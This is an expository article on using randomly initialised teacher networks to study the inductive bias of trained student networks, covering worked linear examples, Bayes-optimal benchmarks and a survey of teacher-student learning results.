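# Randomly initialised teacher networks as a tool for studying inductive bias

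## What a random teacher is and why researchers use one

A random teacher is a neural network whose weights an experimenter draws from a chosen probability distribution and never trains. Its outputs serve as the training targets for a second network, the student, which usually has the same architecture. Physicists began using such pairs in the late 1980s to study how networks learn from examples. They are now also a common tool for studying inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to one solution rather than another when the training data allow both. Researchers train the student only to see which function it ends up computing and whether anything other than the training data accounts for that.

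### Networks, losses and solutions

A neural network is a function containing adjustable numbers, its weights. Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, starts from the linear model $y=\sum_i w_i x_i$, in which the weight $w_i$ sets how much of the input component $x_i$ reaches the output $y$. Most networks put a layer of hidden units between input and output. With $K$ hidden units the function is

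$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, g(w_k\cdot x),$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights into unit $k$, $v_k$ is the weight out of it, and $g$ is a fixed non-linear function, the activation function. A popular choice is the ReLU, $g(z)=\max(z,0)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, and the architecture is everything about the function except their values.

In a regression problem each training input $x_\mu$ comes with a number $y_\mu$, the regression target. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the outputs close to the targets, and the usual measure of the mismatch over $P$ examples is the squared loss:

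$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\bigl(f(x_\mu;\theta)-y_\mu\bigr)^2.$$

Gradient descent lowers this training loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A low training loss does not guarantee a low error on new inputs, so researchers measure that error, called the generalisation error, separately. When a teacher network supplies the targets, the generalisation error is the function distance between student and teacher, which is the average squared difference between their outputs on new inputs. Many papers multiply this average by one half.

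An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit the data. Many settings of its weights can therefore fit every training example exactly, or to within a stated tolerance, and each such setting is called an interpolating solution. For example, a linear model with two weights and a single training example, the input (1, 1) with target 2, has zero loss whenever its weights add up to 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all meet this condition, but at the new input (1, 0) they give 2, 1 and 0. The data do not favour any of these solutions, and the one gradient descent reaches here depends on its starting weights. Because the two input components are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so a run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and a run from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0).

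*Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (2026) defines inductive bias as "a preference for learning certain functions over others". This bias can have several sources at once, and some can contribute far more than others. In *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, Dangol (2026) simulated circuits of adjustable resistors with more trainable parts than the task constrained. On one fixed task, 40 random starting directions produced input-output maps that lay a median of 16 per cent from their mean. Changing the learning rule from the same start moved the map by a median of at most 0.13 per cent.

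### The setup

The experimenter fixes an architecture $f$, draws the teacher's weights $\theta^*$ once and freezes them. The next step is to draw inputs $x$ and compute a target for each:

$$y=f(x;\theta^*).$$

A student $f(x;\theta)$ of the same form then starts from its own random weights and trains on the pairs $(x,y)$. The student's loss uses only the teacher's outputs, not its weights $\theta^*$. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, describe the teacher as "serving only to create a learning problem". Their teacher has one hidden layer and a single output, and each of its weights comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the preceding layer. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) uses a slightly deeper teacher,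 a ReLU network 100 units wide with a single output. The inputs are random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions.

A target function is realisable if some setting of the student's weights reproduces it exactly. When the student has the teacher's architecture, the target is always realisable, since $\theta=\theta^*$ reproduces it. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, distinguish realisable ($K=M$), over-realisable ($K>M$) and unrealisable ($K<M$) problems, where $M$ is the number of hidden units in the teacher and $K$ the number in the student. The over-realisable case also counts as realisable here, because the student can copy the teacher by giving its surplus units zero weight.

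In this literature, "overparameterised" can mean that a student has more hidden units than its teacher or that it has more weights than training examples. Goldt, Advani and colleagues, in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, use the first definition. They consider it cleaner than the second, which they find poorly justified for non-linear functions. A student can meet one definition without meeting the other. A student exactly as wide as its teacher, trained on a handful of examples, has many interpolating solutions that compute different functions. A student twice as wide, trained on unlimited data, also has many zero-loss weight settings, but they all agree with the teacher on the inputs the data cover.

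Even when the student and teacher have matching widths, $\theta^*$ is not the only parameter setting that reproduces the teacher exactly. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. The teacher-equivalent set contains every student parameter setting that computes the teacher's function on all inputs. For a finite training set, it is part of a usually much larger set of interpolating solutions, and inductive bias can affect which of these solutions training reaches.

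### What the experimenter gains

With a realisable target and no added noise, a zero-loss solution exists, so a poor fit cannot come from lack of capacity. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) rely on this guarantee in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*. They trained many students on each teacher, from different random starts, and counted a student as successful only if its loss fell below $10^{-18}$. Some students with as many hidden units as the teacher succeeded and others got stuck. In some of the failures, a ReLU unit had drifted to the edge of the data, where it was on for every example or off for every example. In others, all the units still switched on and off within the data but had settled into a wrong arrangement. On a natural dataset, a student might have had the same high loss only because the network was too small. Noise weakens the guarantee.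 *Deep Learning for Random Objects in Metric Spaces* (2026) adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its teacher's outputs, so even the teacher's own weights leave a residual loss.

The experimenter also knows the right answer for every input. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* that for a realistic image dataset such as CIFAR10, the joint distribution of inputs and labels is inaccessible, so a fixed test set has to be used instead. A teacher can label as many fresh inputs as the experimenter likes, including inputs far from the training data, where interpolating solutions may differ most. The experimenter can also inspect the teacher's internals. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) trains students wider than their teacher and matches each student unit to the teacher unit with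 the most similar weights, which would be impossible with a natural dataset.

Researchers studying inductive bias use random teachers mainly because regularities in a natural task can be mistaken for the learner's own preferences. Suppose that students trained on photographs all learn smooth functions, whose outputs change little when the input changes little. The learner may favour smoothness, or the correct labels may themselves vary smoothly from one photograph to the next, in which case any competent learner would learn a smooth function. A random teacher rules out the usual form of the second explanation, because its target function does not come from a natural task. But a random network has structure of its own, which could still explain what the students learn.

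Teachers are also easy to redraw, so researchers can average a result over many target functions and report error bars. *LingSante-Pulse* (2026), a study of pretraining on physiological recordings, tests its model on newly drawn random teachers and reports the standard deviation across them, holding the patients fixed. The *Random Objects* simulation instead generates one teacher and keeps it for every repetition, so its averages cover variation in the data but not between teachers. This can matter a good deal, because Sandbrink and colleagues found that teachers drawn from a single distribution varied widely in difficulty. Training more students on each teacher does not make up for having few teachers. If 50 students train on each of 10 teachers, a claim about teachers in general rests on 10 independent draws, not 500. Dangol likewise counts 36 circuit runs as six independent replications,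 because they came from six circuit layouts with six starting points each.

Random teachers also let researchers adjust a task's difficulty by changing one property while holding the rest fixed, which is seldom possible with natural tasks. Sandbrink and colleagues varied the teacher's width and the input dimension separately, each from 2 to 16. Students reached zero loss less often with wider teachers and more often with higher-dimensional inputs. In *Deep Learning for Random Objects in Metric Spaces*, at most the first eight input components affect the teacher's output, so adding components beyond those enlarges the input space without complicating the target function.

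Finally, some cases have exact solutions. Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, treated networks whose output is a plain sum of hidden units with the activation $g(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped curve. Their inputs are isotropic, with independent components of equal variance. The error on new inputs then depends on the weights only through three tables of overlaps (dot products of weight vectors): $Q_{ik}$ between student units, $T_{nm}$ between teacher units, and $R_{in}$ between student unit $i$ and teacher unit $n$. Averaging over all inputs gives

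$$\epsilon_g=\frac1\pi\Bigl[\sum_{i,k}\arcsin\tfrac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+Q_{kk})}}+\sum_{n,m}\arcsin\tfrac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{(1+T_{nn})(1+T_{mm})}}-2\sum_{i,n}\arcsin\tfrac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+T_{nn})}}\Bigr].$$

If the student copies the teacher unit for unit, the three tables coincide and the error is zero. For inputs with very many dimensions, the overlaps follow a small set of differential equations during training, so a researcher can compute the whole course of learning without simulating the network. In the solution for three hidden units in each network, the error stays near 0.0203 for a while, and every student unit resembles all three teacher units equally. This symmetry then breaks, each student unit comes to match one teacher unit, and the error decays to zero.

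### Other ways to supply targets

Random labels serve a different purpose from a random teacher. The experimenter draws a random teacher once, and it then determines every label. With random labels, the experimenter draws each label independently, so the labels in the training set carry no information about any others. Yoshino (2020), in *From complex to simple*, analyses the same deep network under both schemes. With random labels, adding examples shrinks the set of weights that fit them until none remain, and the point at which this happens defines the network's storage capacity. With a random teacher of exactly the same architecture, some weights always fit the examples, because the teacher's own weights do, and once there are enough examples the student's weights begin to approach the teacher's. Random labels therefore measure how much a network can memorise, since they contain no rule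 for it to learn. For two-class labels, Krzakala (2019) puts the expected error on new cases at one half, however well the training went.

A hand-designed target has a right answer for every input. Classic examples are XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and parity, which extends XOR to many inputs. The experimenter knows exactly what structure such a function has, which makes it a good choice for studying that structure. But the results may hold only for the particular regularity built into the task. The experimenter also has to check that the network being trained is large enough to represent the target. XOR requires two hidden units, and periodic functions require a great many units of the common kinds.

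Practitioners care about natural datasets, whose inputs have correlations that isotropic inputs lack, so a finding from random teachers still needs checking on real tasks. But an experimenter cannot redraw the process that generated a natural dataset or look up the true function's value at inputs outside the dataset, and both are possible with a random teacher.

Knowledge distillation also uses the terms teacher and student, but its teacher is a trained model, and the aim is usually to pass that model's abilities on to the student. A trained teacher has fitted its data imperfectly, so it has biases that a student can pick up by matching its predictions. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) tries to correct this by using the teacher to estimate the errors in the student's predictions instead of supplying new targets. In a study of inductive bias, a student that inherited the teacher's biases would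 show a mix of its own biases and those of the learner that trained the teacher. A random teacher has no biases from training to pass on, and its outputs are correct by definition.

### History

The setup came out of statistical physics, where researchers had been calculating how many random patterns a network can store. Krzakala's slides trace it to papers by Carnevali and Patarnello (1987), Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989), and Gardner and Derrida (1989), while Goldt and colleagues credit Gardner and Derrida with introducing the model. Gardner and Derrida's paper still refers to the storage problem in its title, *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) explicitly distinguishes its approach from earlier studies that used randomly defined rules. It takes its rule from a reference perceptron, a network with a single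 layer of weights.

These physicists wanted to find the learning curve, the error on new inputs as a function of the number of examples. In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991) made the target realisable by having it "given by another perceptron of identical architecture". Their longer paper, *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), added unrealisable rules. They found that the number of examples generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. For networks with continuous weights and smooth activations, the error then falls as an inverse power of the number of examples, whereas some networks with discrete weights jump abruptly from poor to perfect generalisation. In 1995, Saad and Solla extended the approach to networks with a hidden layer. They gave the teacher units in their worked example perpendicular weight vectors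 of length one, so the teacher was not strictly random, because independent random draws only approximate such vectors when the inputs have many dimensions.

Couto and colleagues date the revival of the method to the work of Goldt, Advani and colleagues, which appeared in 2019. By then the puzzle was why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all, and one popular answer held that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on one or a few examples at a time) steers them to good solutions whatever their size. Goldt and colleagues proved that the 1995 equations are correct in the limit of large inputs, and then applied them to students with $L=K-M$ more hidden units than the teacher. When they trained only the first layer of S-shaped units, on targets with a little noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and at a small learning rate $\eta$, the final error came out as approximately

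$$\epsilon_g^*\approx\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\Bigl(L+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Bigr).$$

When only one layer is trained, every surplus student unit adds to the error, because it has no teacher unit to match and fits noise instead. When both layers were trained, larger students of the same kind did better, apparently because several student units matched the same teacher unit and averaged out some of the noise. The training algorithm was the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain why the large networks generalised.

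## Deciding what the learner's choice is compared with

A student network's preference can be measured only against a reference. Suppose that 95 of 100 students trained on the same data compute smooth functions. If only 5 per cent of random networks that fit the data do so, training strongly favours smoothness. If 95 per cent do, the architecture and the data already explain the result, and training has added nothing. The reference can also be a second learner that differs from the first in one component, or an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of the data.

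### From one solution to a distribution

Let $S(D)$ be the set of interpolating solutions for a training set $D$. A training run that fits the data ends at one member of this set, and another run on the same data usually ends at a different one because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A learner therefore produces a probability distribution over $S(D)$, and its inductive bias is the difference between that distribution and a reference distribution over the same set. Estimating this bias requires training many students on each training set, because pooling one student from each of many training sets would mix the learner's own variation with changes in the set of solutions.

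One natural reference is a sample from the posterior over weights. To construct this posterior, Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, start from the distribution the teacher was drawn from (the prior), discard all weights that get any training label wrong, and rescale the rest so that the probabilities add up to one.

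The comparison should be between functions, since reordering a student's hidden units changes its weights but not the function it computes. A reference distribution that is uniform over weights still gives some functions much higher probability than others, because far more weight settings produce them.

### A worked example

A linear model with two weights, $f(x;w)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, has one training example, $x=(2,1)$ with target $y=2$. The interpolating solutions are the points on the line $2w_1+w_2=2$. The solution with the smallest squared norm, $w_1^2+w_2^2$, is the point on the line nearest the origin, (0.8, 0.4). The solution with the smallest absolute sum, $|w_1|+|w_2|$, is (1, 0), where the sum is 1, compared with 1.2 at (0.8, 0.4).

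Gradient descent from (0, 0) finds the smallest-norm solution. The gradient always points along the input (2, 1), so the weights move in that direction until they reach the line of solutions. An experimenter can use this as the baseline and change one component of the learner at a time.

*Starting weights.* Gradient descent from (0, 1) again moves along (2, 1), but now it meets the line at (0.4, 1.2).

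*Optimiser.* Adam is a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Here the gradient for $w_1$ is always twice the gradient for $w_2$. The division cancels this factor, so both weights move by equal amounts and a run from (0, 0) ends at (0.667, 0.667).

*Architecture.* Replace each weight by $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and train the $u$'s and $v$'s, all starting at a small value $a$. The model can still compute every linear function and no others, and it still starts from $w=(0,0)$. With very small steps, however, gradient descent now gives

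$$w_i=2a^2\sinh(4x_iR),$$

where $R$ grows during training and is the same for both weights. The weight with the larger input pulls ahead exponentially, and for $a=0.01$ the run ends at (0.995, 0.010).

*Explicit penalty.* Adding a very small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss moves the minimum to almost exactly (1, 0), whatever the starting weights. A very small squared-norm penalty moves it to (0.8, 0.4) instead. A larger penalty also worsens the fit. With 0.1 times the squared norm added to the squared error, the minimum is at (0.784, 0.392), and the prediction for the training example is 1.96 instead of 2.

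We score these solutions by assuming that new inputs are isotropic with unit variance. The function distance between two linear models is then the squared distance between their weight vectors. The teachers (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) both output the target of 2 on the training example, so the data don't determine which teacher the student is learning from.

| Change from the baseline | Solution reached | Error if the teacher is (1, 0) | Error if the teacher is (0.5, 1) |
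|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Start at (0, 1) | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| Adam | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Weights rebuilt as $u^2-v^2$ | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| Tiny absolute-sum penalty | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.25 |

The smallest-absolute-sum solution has a lower error than the smallest-norm solution with the first teacher and a higher error with the second, although neither learner has changed. Error against a teacher therefore measures how well a learner's bias agrees with that teacher, and a low error does not show what that bias is. Averaging over many teachers does not solve this, because the average still depends on the distribution they were drawn from.

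Changing one component at a time can also mislead, because components interact. If the $u$'s and $v$'s start at 10 instead of 0.01, the rebuilt model ends at (0.8, 0.4), as the original does. The preference for (1, 0) therefore comes from the architecture and the small starting values together, but an experimenter who tried only the small starting values would attribute it to the architecture alone. Testing both architectures at two starting scales would reveal the interaction but take twice as many runs.

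### The Bayes-optimal learner

Using an ideal learner as the reference avoids having to pick a second training procedure. The ideal learner knows the architecture and the prior, but not the teacher's weights. It applies Bayes' rule to the data to obtain the posterior, the distribution of teachers that could have produced them. Under squared error, its best prediction at a new input $x$ is the posterior mean $m(x)$, the average output at $x$ of teachers drawn from the posterior. If $V(x)$ is the variance of those outputs, any prediction $a$ has expected squared error $V(x)+(a-m(x))^2$, which is smallest at $a=m(x)$. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, call this smallest achievable error Bayes-optimal and treat it as a benchmark for every method.

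A posterior sample does worse than the ideal learner, by a factor that follows from a symmetry between the sample and the teacher. If the experimenter draws the teacher from the same prior that the ideal learner uses, then, given the data, the teacher's weights and the sample's weights are independent draws from the posterior. As Benatti and colleagues put it, the teacher and posterior samples "can therefore be exchanged in statistical averages". Physicists call this the Nishimori condition. *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (2023) states it for general inference problems and proves it directly from Bayes' rule.

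The expected squared difference between two independent draws from one distribution is twice that distribution's variance. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x;\theta')-f(x;\theta^*))^2\mid D\bigr]=2V(x),\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[(m(x)-f(x;\theta^*))^2\mid D\bigr]=V(x),$$

where $\theta'$ is the posterior sample. Averaging over inputs keeps the ratio, so a posterior sample has exactly twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean. *The committee machine* (2018) derives this for two-layer networks, and *Exact theory of next-token prediction* (2026) obtains the same factor in a model of sequence prediction.

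The two-weight example confirms it. Let both teacher weights be independent standard Gaussians. The training example fixes the part of the teacher along (2, 1) and carries no information about the part at right angles to it. The teachers that fit are therefore

$$w^*=(0.8,\,0.4)+s\,\frac{(1,-2)}{\sqrt5},$$

with $s$ still a standard Gaussian, and the error of a solution is the squared difference between its $s$ and the teacher's. The posterior mean has $s=0$ and an expected error of 1.0. The smallest-absolute-sum solution has $s\approx0.447$ and an expected error of $1+0.2=1.2$. A posterior sample has a random $s$ of its own, which adds another 1, for a total of 2.0.

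Because the smallest-norm solution is the posterior mean here, it performs best on average over Gaussian teachers. This result follows from the experimenter's choice of prior, so it is not evidence that small norms are a good bias in general.

Gradient descent in this example never changes $s$, because every step is parallel to (2, 1). A student whose starting weights are drawn from the teacher's prior therefore ends at an exact posterior sample, with an expected error of 2.0. If the starting weights have standard deviation 0.1 instead of 1, the expected error falls to 1.01. Ordinary training can end anywhere between the posterior mean and a posterior sample, depending only on the scale of the starting weights.

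For a learner of any kind, the excess over the benchmark splits into two parts. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the output of a student from one random run and $\bar f(x)$ the average over runs on the same data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-f^*)^2\mid D\bigr]=V+(\bar f-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f),$$

where $f^*$ is the teacher's output and every term refers to the same input. The middle term is the displacement of the average student from the posterior mean, and the last is the spread between runs. For a posterior sample the displacement is zero and the spread equals $V$, as *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) also finds by splitting the error in this way. The smallest-absolute-sum solution has no spread, and its whole excess of 0.2 is displacement.

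To get the factor of two when the error is measured against noisy test targets, the experimenter must first subtract the noise variance from both errors, as *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) shows. The sampler's prior must also match the teacher's. In the two-weight example, a student that samples as if the weights had standard deviation 1 has 1.25 times the optimal error when the teacher's weights have standard deviation 2, and 5 times the optimal error when they have standard deviation 0.5. So an experimenter who scales the student's starting weights differently from the teacher's should not expect a ratio of two, even if the student samples perfectly.

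The factor is also specific to squared error. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) studies perceptrons that sort inputs into two classes and gives a formula for the error of many students voting together. If the overlaps between teacher and student and between two students are both 0.5, a single student misclassifies a third of new inputs and the vote misclassifies a quarter, a ratio of only 4/3.

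The posterior mean averages the students' outputs rather than their weights. In a linear model both averages give the same function, but in a network with hidden units, a single student of the same width generally cannot compute the average of many students' outputs. This limit may explain some of the gap between one trained network and the Bayes-optimal learner.

### Gradient descent against the benchmark

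Drawing posterior samples from a real network is hard. Guess-and-check, which *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) compares with gradient descent, quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. Thériault notes that posterior sampling is generally less efficient than ordinary training but allows exact calculation, so most comparisons calculate the benchmark from theory and simulate only the students.

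Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, showed that when the teacher is a random ReLU network with $W$ weights, an optimal learner needs at most about $W/\epsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its expected error down to $\epsilon$. In an early set of experiments, run in 2022, Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy (2023, *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?*) tested whether ordinary training could match this rate. Their teachers had $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU units and Gaussian weights, with $d$ and $M$ ranging over powers of two from 1 to 128. The output noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 or 0.2. For each setting, they doubled the number of examples until the average error over at least 32 trials, each with a new teacher, fell below the target. They measured error as the function distance divided by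 $2\sigma^2$, with targets of 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

The number of examples needed grew almost in proportion to $dM/\epsilon$, at about $1.79\,dM/\epsilon$ for the lower noise level and $1.11\,dM/\epsilon$ for the higher. With 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and a target error of 0.1, that is about 73,000 examples at the lower noise level. At very small errors the requirement grew noticeably faster than $1/\epsilon$. These results are compatible with earlier theorems showing that gradient methods need a number of examples or steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the input dimension or the width. Those theorems apply only when the method must succeed on every possible teacher, whereas Zhu and colleagues averaged over random teachers.

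These experiments provide little information about the gap itself, and a student with twice the optimal error could easily have passed this test. The theoretical rate is an upper bound with unspecified logarithmic factors, and Zhu and colleagues knew of no tight lower bound for randomly drawn teachers. They also doubled the number of examples at each step, so they found each requirement only to within a factor of two. The definitions also differ. Jeon and colleagues count the examples needed for the average error over the whole learning process to reach $\epsilon$, while Zhu and colleagues count those needed for the final error to reach it. An optimal learner needs no more examples under the second definition, and usually fewer.

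The near-optimal rates in the experiments are also a result about the whole training procedure, not just gradient descent. The students were trained with Adam, and an automatic search chose each student's width by its error on a held-out fifth of the examples. Training stopped when the held-out error stopped improving, so the students did not have to interpolate their noisy targets. The width search mattered a good deal. At the lower noise level, students with the teacher's width had 2.77 times the error of the tuned students by geometric mean, though the median ratio was only 1.51. Using the median width that the search had found for similar teachers still raised the error by a factor of 1.59.

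Maillard and colleagues could compare errors directly because they derived a formula for the Bayes-optimal error of a one-hidden-layer network with the activation $g(z)=z^2$. The formula applies to large networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension $d$ and whose number of examples is proportional to $d^2$. Students started from weights drawn from the teacher's prior. Without noise, single runs of gradient descent reached twice the Bayes-optimal error, and averaging the outputs of students from different starts brought the error very close to the optimum. Posterior samples would give the same results, so Maillard and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that gradient descent is sampling the interpolating solutions.

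The two numbers fit that account but do not establish it, because they depend only on the average and spread of the students. In the two-weight example, a learner that ended at $s=1$ or $s=-1$ with equal probability would also have an expected error of 2.0 for a single student and 1.0 after averaging, but it would never produce any of the other posterior samples. An experimenter would have to compare the full distributions of functions to rule out such cases.

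Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, studied networks much narrower than their input. In their simulations, the networks had 500 inputs, 10 hidden units and 5,000 trainable weights, and the student had the teacher's output weights. They trained students on noise-free regression targets with either plain gradient descent or Langevin sampling. Langevin sampling adds random noise to every gradient step, so that a long enough run visits weight settings with a probability that falls exponentially with their loss. They compared the results of both methods with predictions from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and with the Bayes-optimal error.

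With few examples, gradient descent and Langevin sampling from random starts had about the same error, and the theory predicted it well. The students were in what Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call a memorisation phase. Hidden units of students trained from different starts on the same data resembled one another but not the teacher's units. The Bayes-optimal error fell to zero at one example per weight, or 5,000 examples. Gradient descent only began to find the teacher's solution at about 2.3 examples per weight with ReLU units and 2.5 with S-shaped units, or roughly 11,500 and 12,500 examples.

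A preference among interpolating solutions does not explain the large gap between these points, because when the Bayes-optimal error is zero, posterior samples all agree with the teacher and almost no other function fits the data. A student that still has a sizeable error must either have failed to fit the data exactly or have found a solution with negligible probability under the prior. The simulations suggest that the good solution is hard to find. Langevin runs that started near the teacher's weights stayed with it, but over part of the same range, runs from random starts did not find it. A small weight penalty also meant that the students were not trained to fit the data exactly. The quadratic networks of Maillard and colleagues have a similar threshold. For a teacher half as wide as its input, the Bayes-optimal error vanishes above $0.375\,d^2$ noise-free examples, which leaves no choice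 between functions to study.

The gap also depended on the penalty. In a calculation with slightly noisy targets, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that no single penalty strength attained the Bayes-optimal error at every number of examples. With few examples, a strong penalty was best because it prevented memorisation. Once there were enough examples to identify the teacher's units, the best strength dropped abruptly. If a study fixed one penalty and varied the number of examples, the gap would therefore appear and disappear for reasons unrelated to the optimiser.

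Each point in their plots comes from a single dataset, with one gradient-descent run and 500 Langevin samples, so the error bars leave out variation between teachers. With few examples, Langevin runs that started near the teacher had errors below the Bayes-optimal value, which is impossible on average for a learner that has only the data. These runs started with information about the teacher and were too short to lose it. When a student beats the benchmark in other experiments, it is worth checking whether the cause is a similar leak or luck with a single teacher.

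### Reading a gap

A student can have a large error without doing worse than the optimal learner. Benatti and colleagues studied a classifier whose output flips back and forth between two classes as the weighted sum of its inputs increases. At one flipping frequency, a posterior sample fitted every training example but still had an error of 0.49999 on new inputs, where guessing gives 0.5. The error dropped to 0.19 once the number of examples passed 3.21 per weight. Below that point the optimal learner is also close to chance, so the student's large error comes from how little information the examples contain about the teacher.

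A gap of zero can also be uninformative. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) studies deep random teachers whose layers are about as wide as their input. When the number of examples is only proportional to the input dimension, no method can learn more than a linear approximation of such a teacher. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared-norm penalty, already achieves the optimal error, so error alone cannot distinguish a deep network that matches the benchmark from a linear model. With many more examples, networks trained by gradient descent learn the teacher almost perfectly and outperform ridge regression.

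When there is a gap, the first thing to try is averaging the outputs of many students trained on the same data from different initialisations. If the averaged output has nearly the Bayes-optimal error, most of the gap came from variation between runs, and the learner has no strong systematic preference relative to the posterior. Any excess error that remains is displacement. It shows that the learner consistently favours different functions than the posterior does, but not which ones, because solutions on opposite sides of the posterior mean can have the same error. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have an expected error of 1.2.

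The size of a gap does not show what caused it either. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) used Adam to train students on noisy targets from a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. The teacher's output weights were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so each unit was harder to detect than the one before. In theory the Bayes-optimal error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ while the number of examples $n$ is too small to reveal all the units, and as $n^{-1}$ afterwards. Students of a suitable width followed both rates closely, but at large $n$ they failed to learn the weakest units, about 5 per cent of the total. Nguyen and Barbier offer two explanations, which their experiments do not distinguish. Efficient algorithms in general may need a stronger signal than the Bayes-optimal learner does, or the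 problem may have been the number of epochs, the learning rate and the rescaling of weights during training.

In the same experiments, students narrower than the teacher did better than students of equal width when examples were limited, because the extra units in the equal-width students fitted noise. Zhu and colleagues found that students four times as wide as the teacher usually beat students of equal width. The teachers Zhu and colleagues used had no built-in ranking of units, and they stopped training early, while Nguyen and Barbier trained for 10,000 epochs. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Training the same students on both kinds of teacher, with and without early stopping, would separate the two explanations.

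## Choosing the teacher, and the structure a random network still has

An error measured against random teachers depends on the distribution they were drawn from. The experimenter has to choose the teacher's width and depth, its activation function, its biases (constants added to each unit's input), the spread of its weights, the scale of its output and the number of teachers to draw. These choices affect how hard the target is to learn and determine how much structure it has, which is usually more than the phrase "free of task structure" suggests.

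### The choices

The teacher usually has the same width as the student, which keeps the target realisable and suits the Bayesian benchmark. A narrower teacher leaves the student with surplus units, which helps in studying overparameterisation. If the teacher is wider, a poor fit may only mean that the student is too small. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) covers all three cases in one sweep, using a teacher with 10 hidden units and students with between 3 and 20.

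Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, point out that learning a very wide random teacher network from a fixed number of examples reduces to learning a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture still sets the correlations between those values, but the examples contain hardly any information about individual units, so an experimenter needs a teacher of moderate width to test whether students find its units.

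Teachers with one hidden layer are the best understood theoretically, but deeper teachers are closer to the networks people use. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning*, deeper random targets are harder to learn, and as the amount of data grows, an optimally trained student matches the teacher's early layers before its later ones. If an experiment compares teachers of different depths at a fixed number of examples, a difference between students may only show how much of its teacher each has learned.

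The activation function has a similar effect on training time. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, analysed teachers and students of equal width $k$, with $k$ proportional to the input dimension and a fresh example at every gradient step. Their students first learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, and during this stage no student unit closely resembles any particular teacher unit. The units start to match up after a number of steps of order

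$$\frac{k^r}{(\log k)^{r-2}},$$

where $r$ is the lowest degree above two that appears when the activation is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. For the S-shaped function tanh, $r=3$. The ReLU has no cubic term, so $r=4$. Apart from the logarithms, doubling the width multiplies the wait by 8 for tanh and by 16 for ReLU. Students of a ReLU teacher that stop at the same step as students of a tanh teacher may look simpler just because they are at an earlier stage.

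Many studies set the teacher's biases to zero. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* does this, as do Sandbrink and colleagues for the teachers they call standard, which have normally distributed input weights and output weights of 1 or −1. Without biases, every unit in the first layer of a ReLU teacher switches on at a boundary through the origin, and doubling an input doubles the output. Few natural tasks scale this way. The students in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* have biases, so they can compute functions that the teacher distribution never produces.

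Weight variance matters much more for some activations than for others. In a bias-free ReLU network, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant only rescales the output. In a tanh network, larger weights push units towards the flat ends of the tanh curve and change the shape of the function the network computes.

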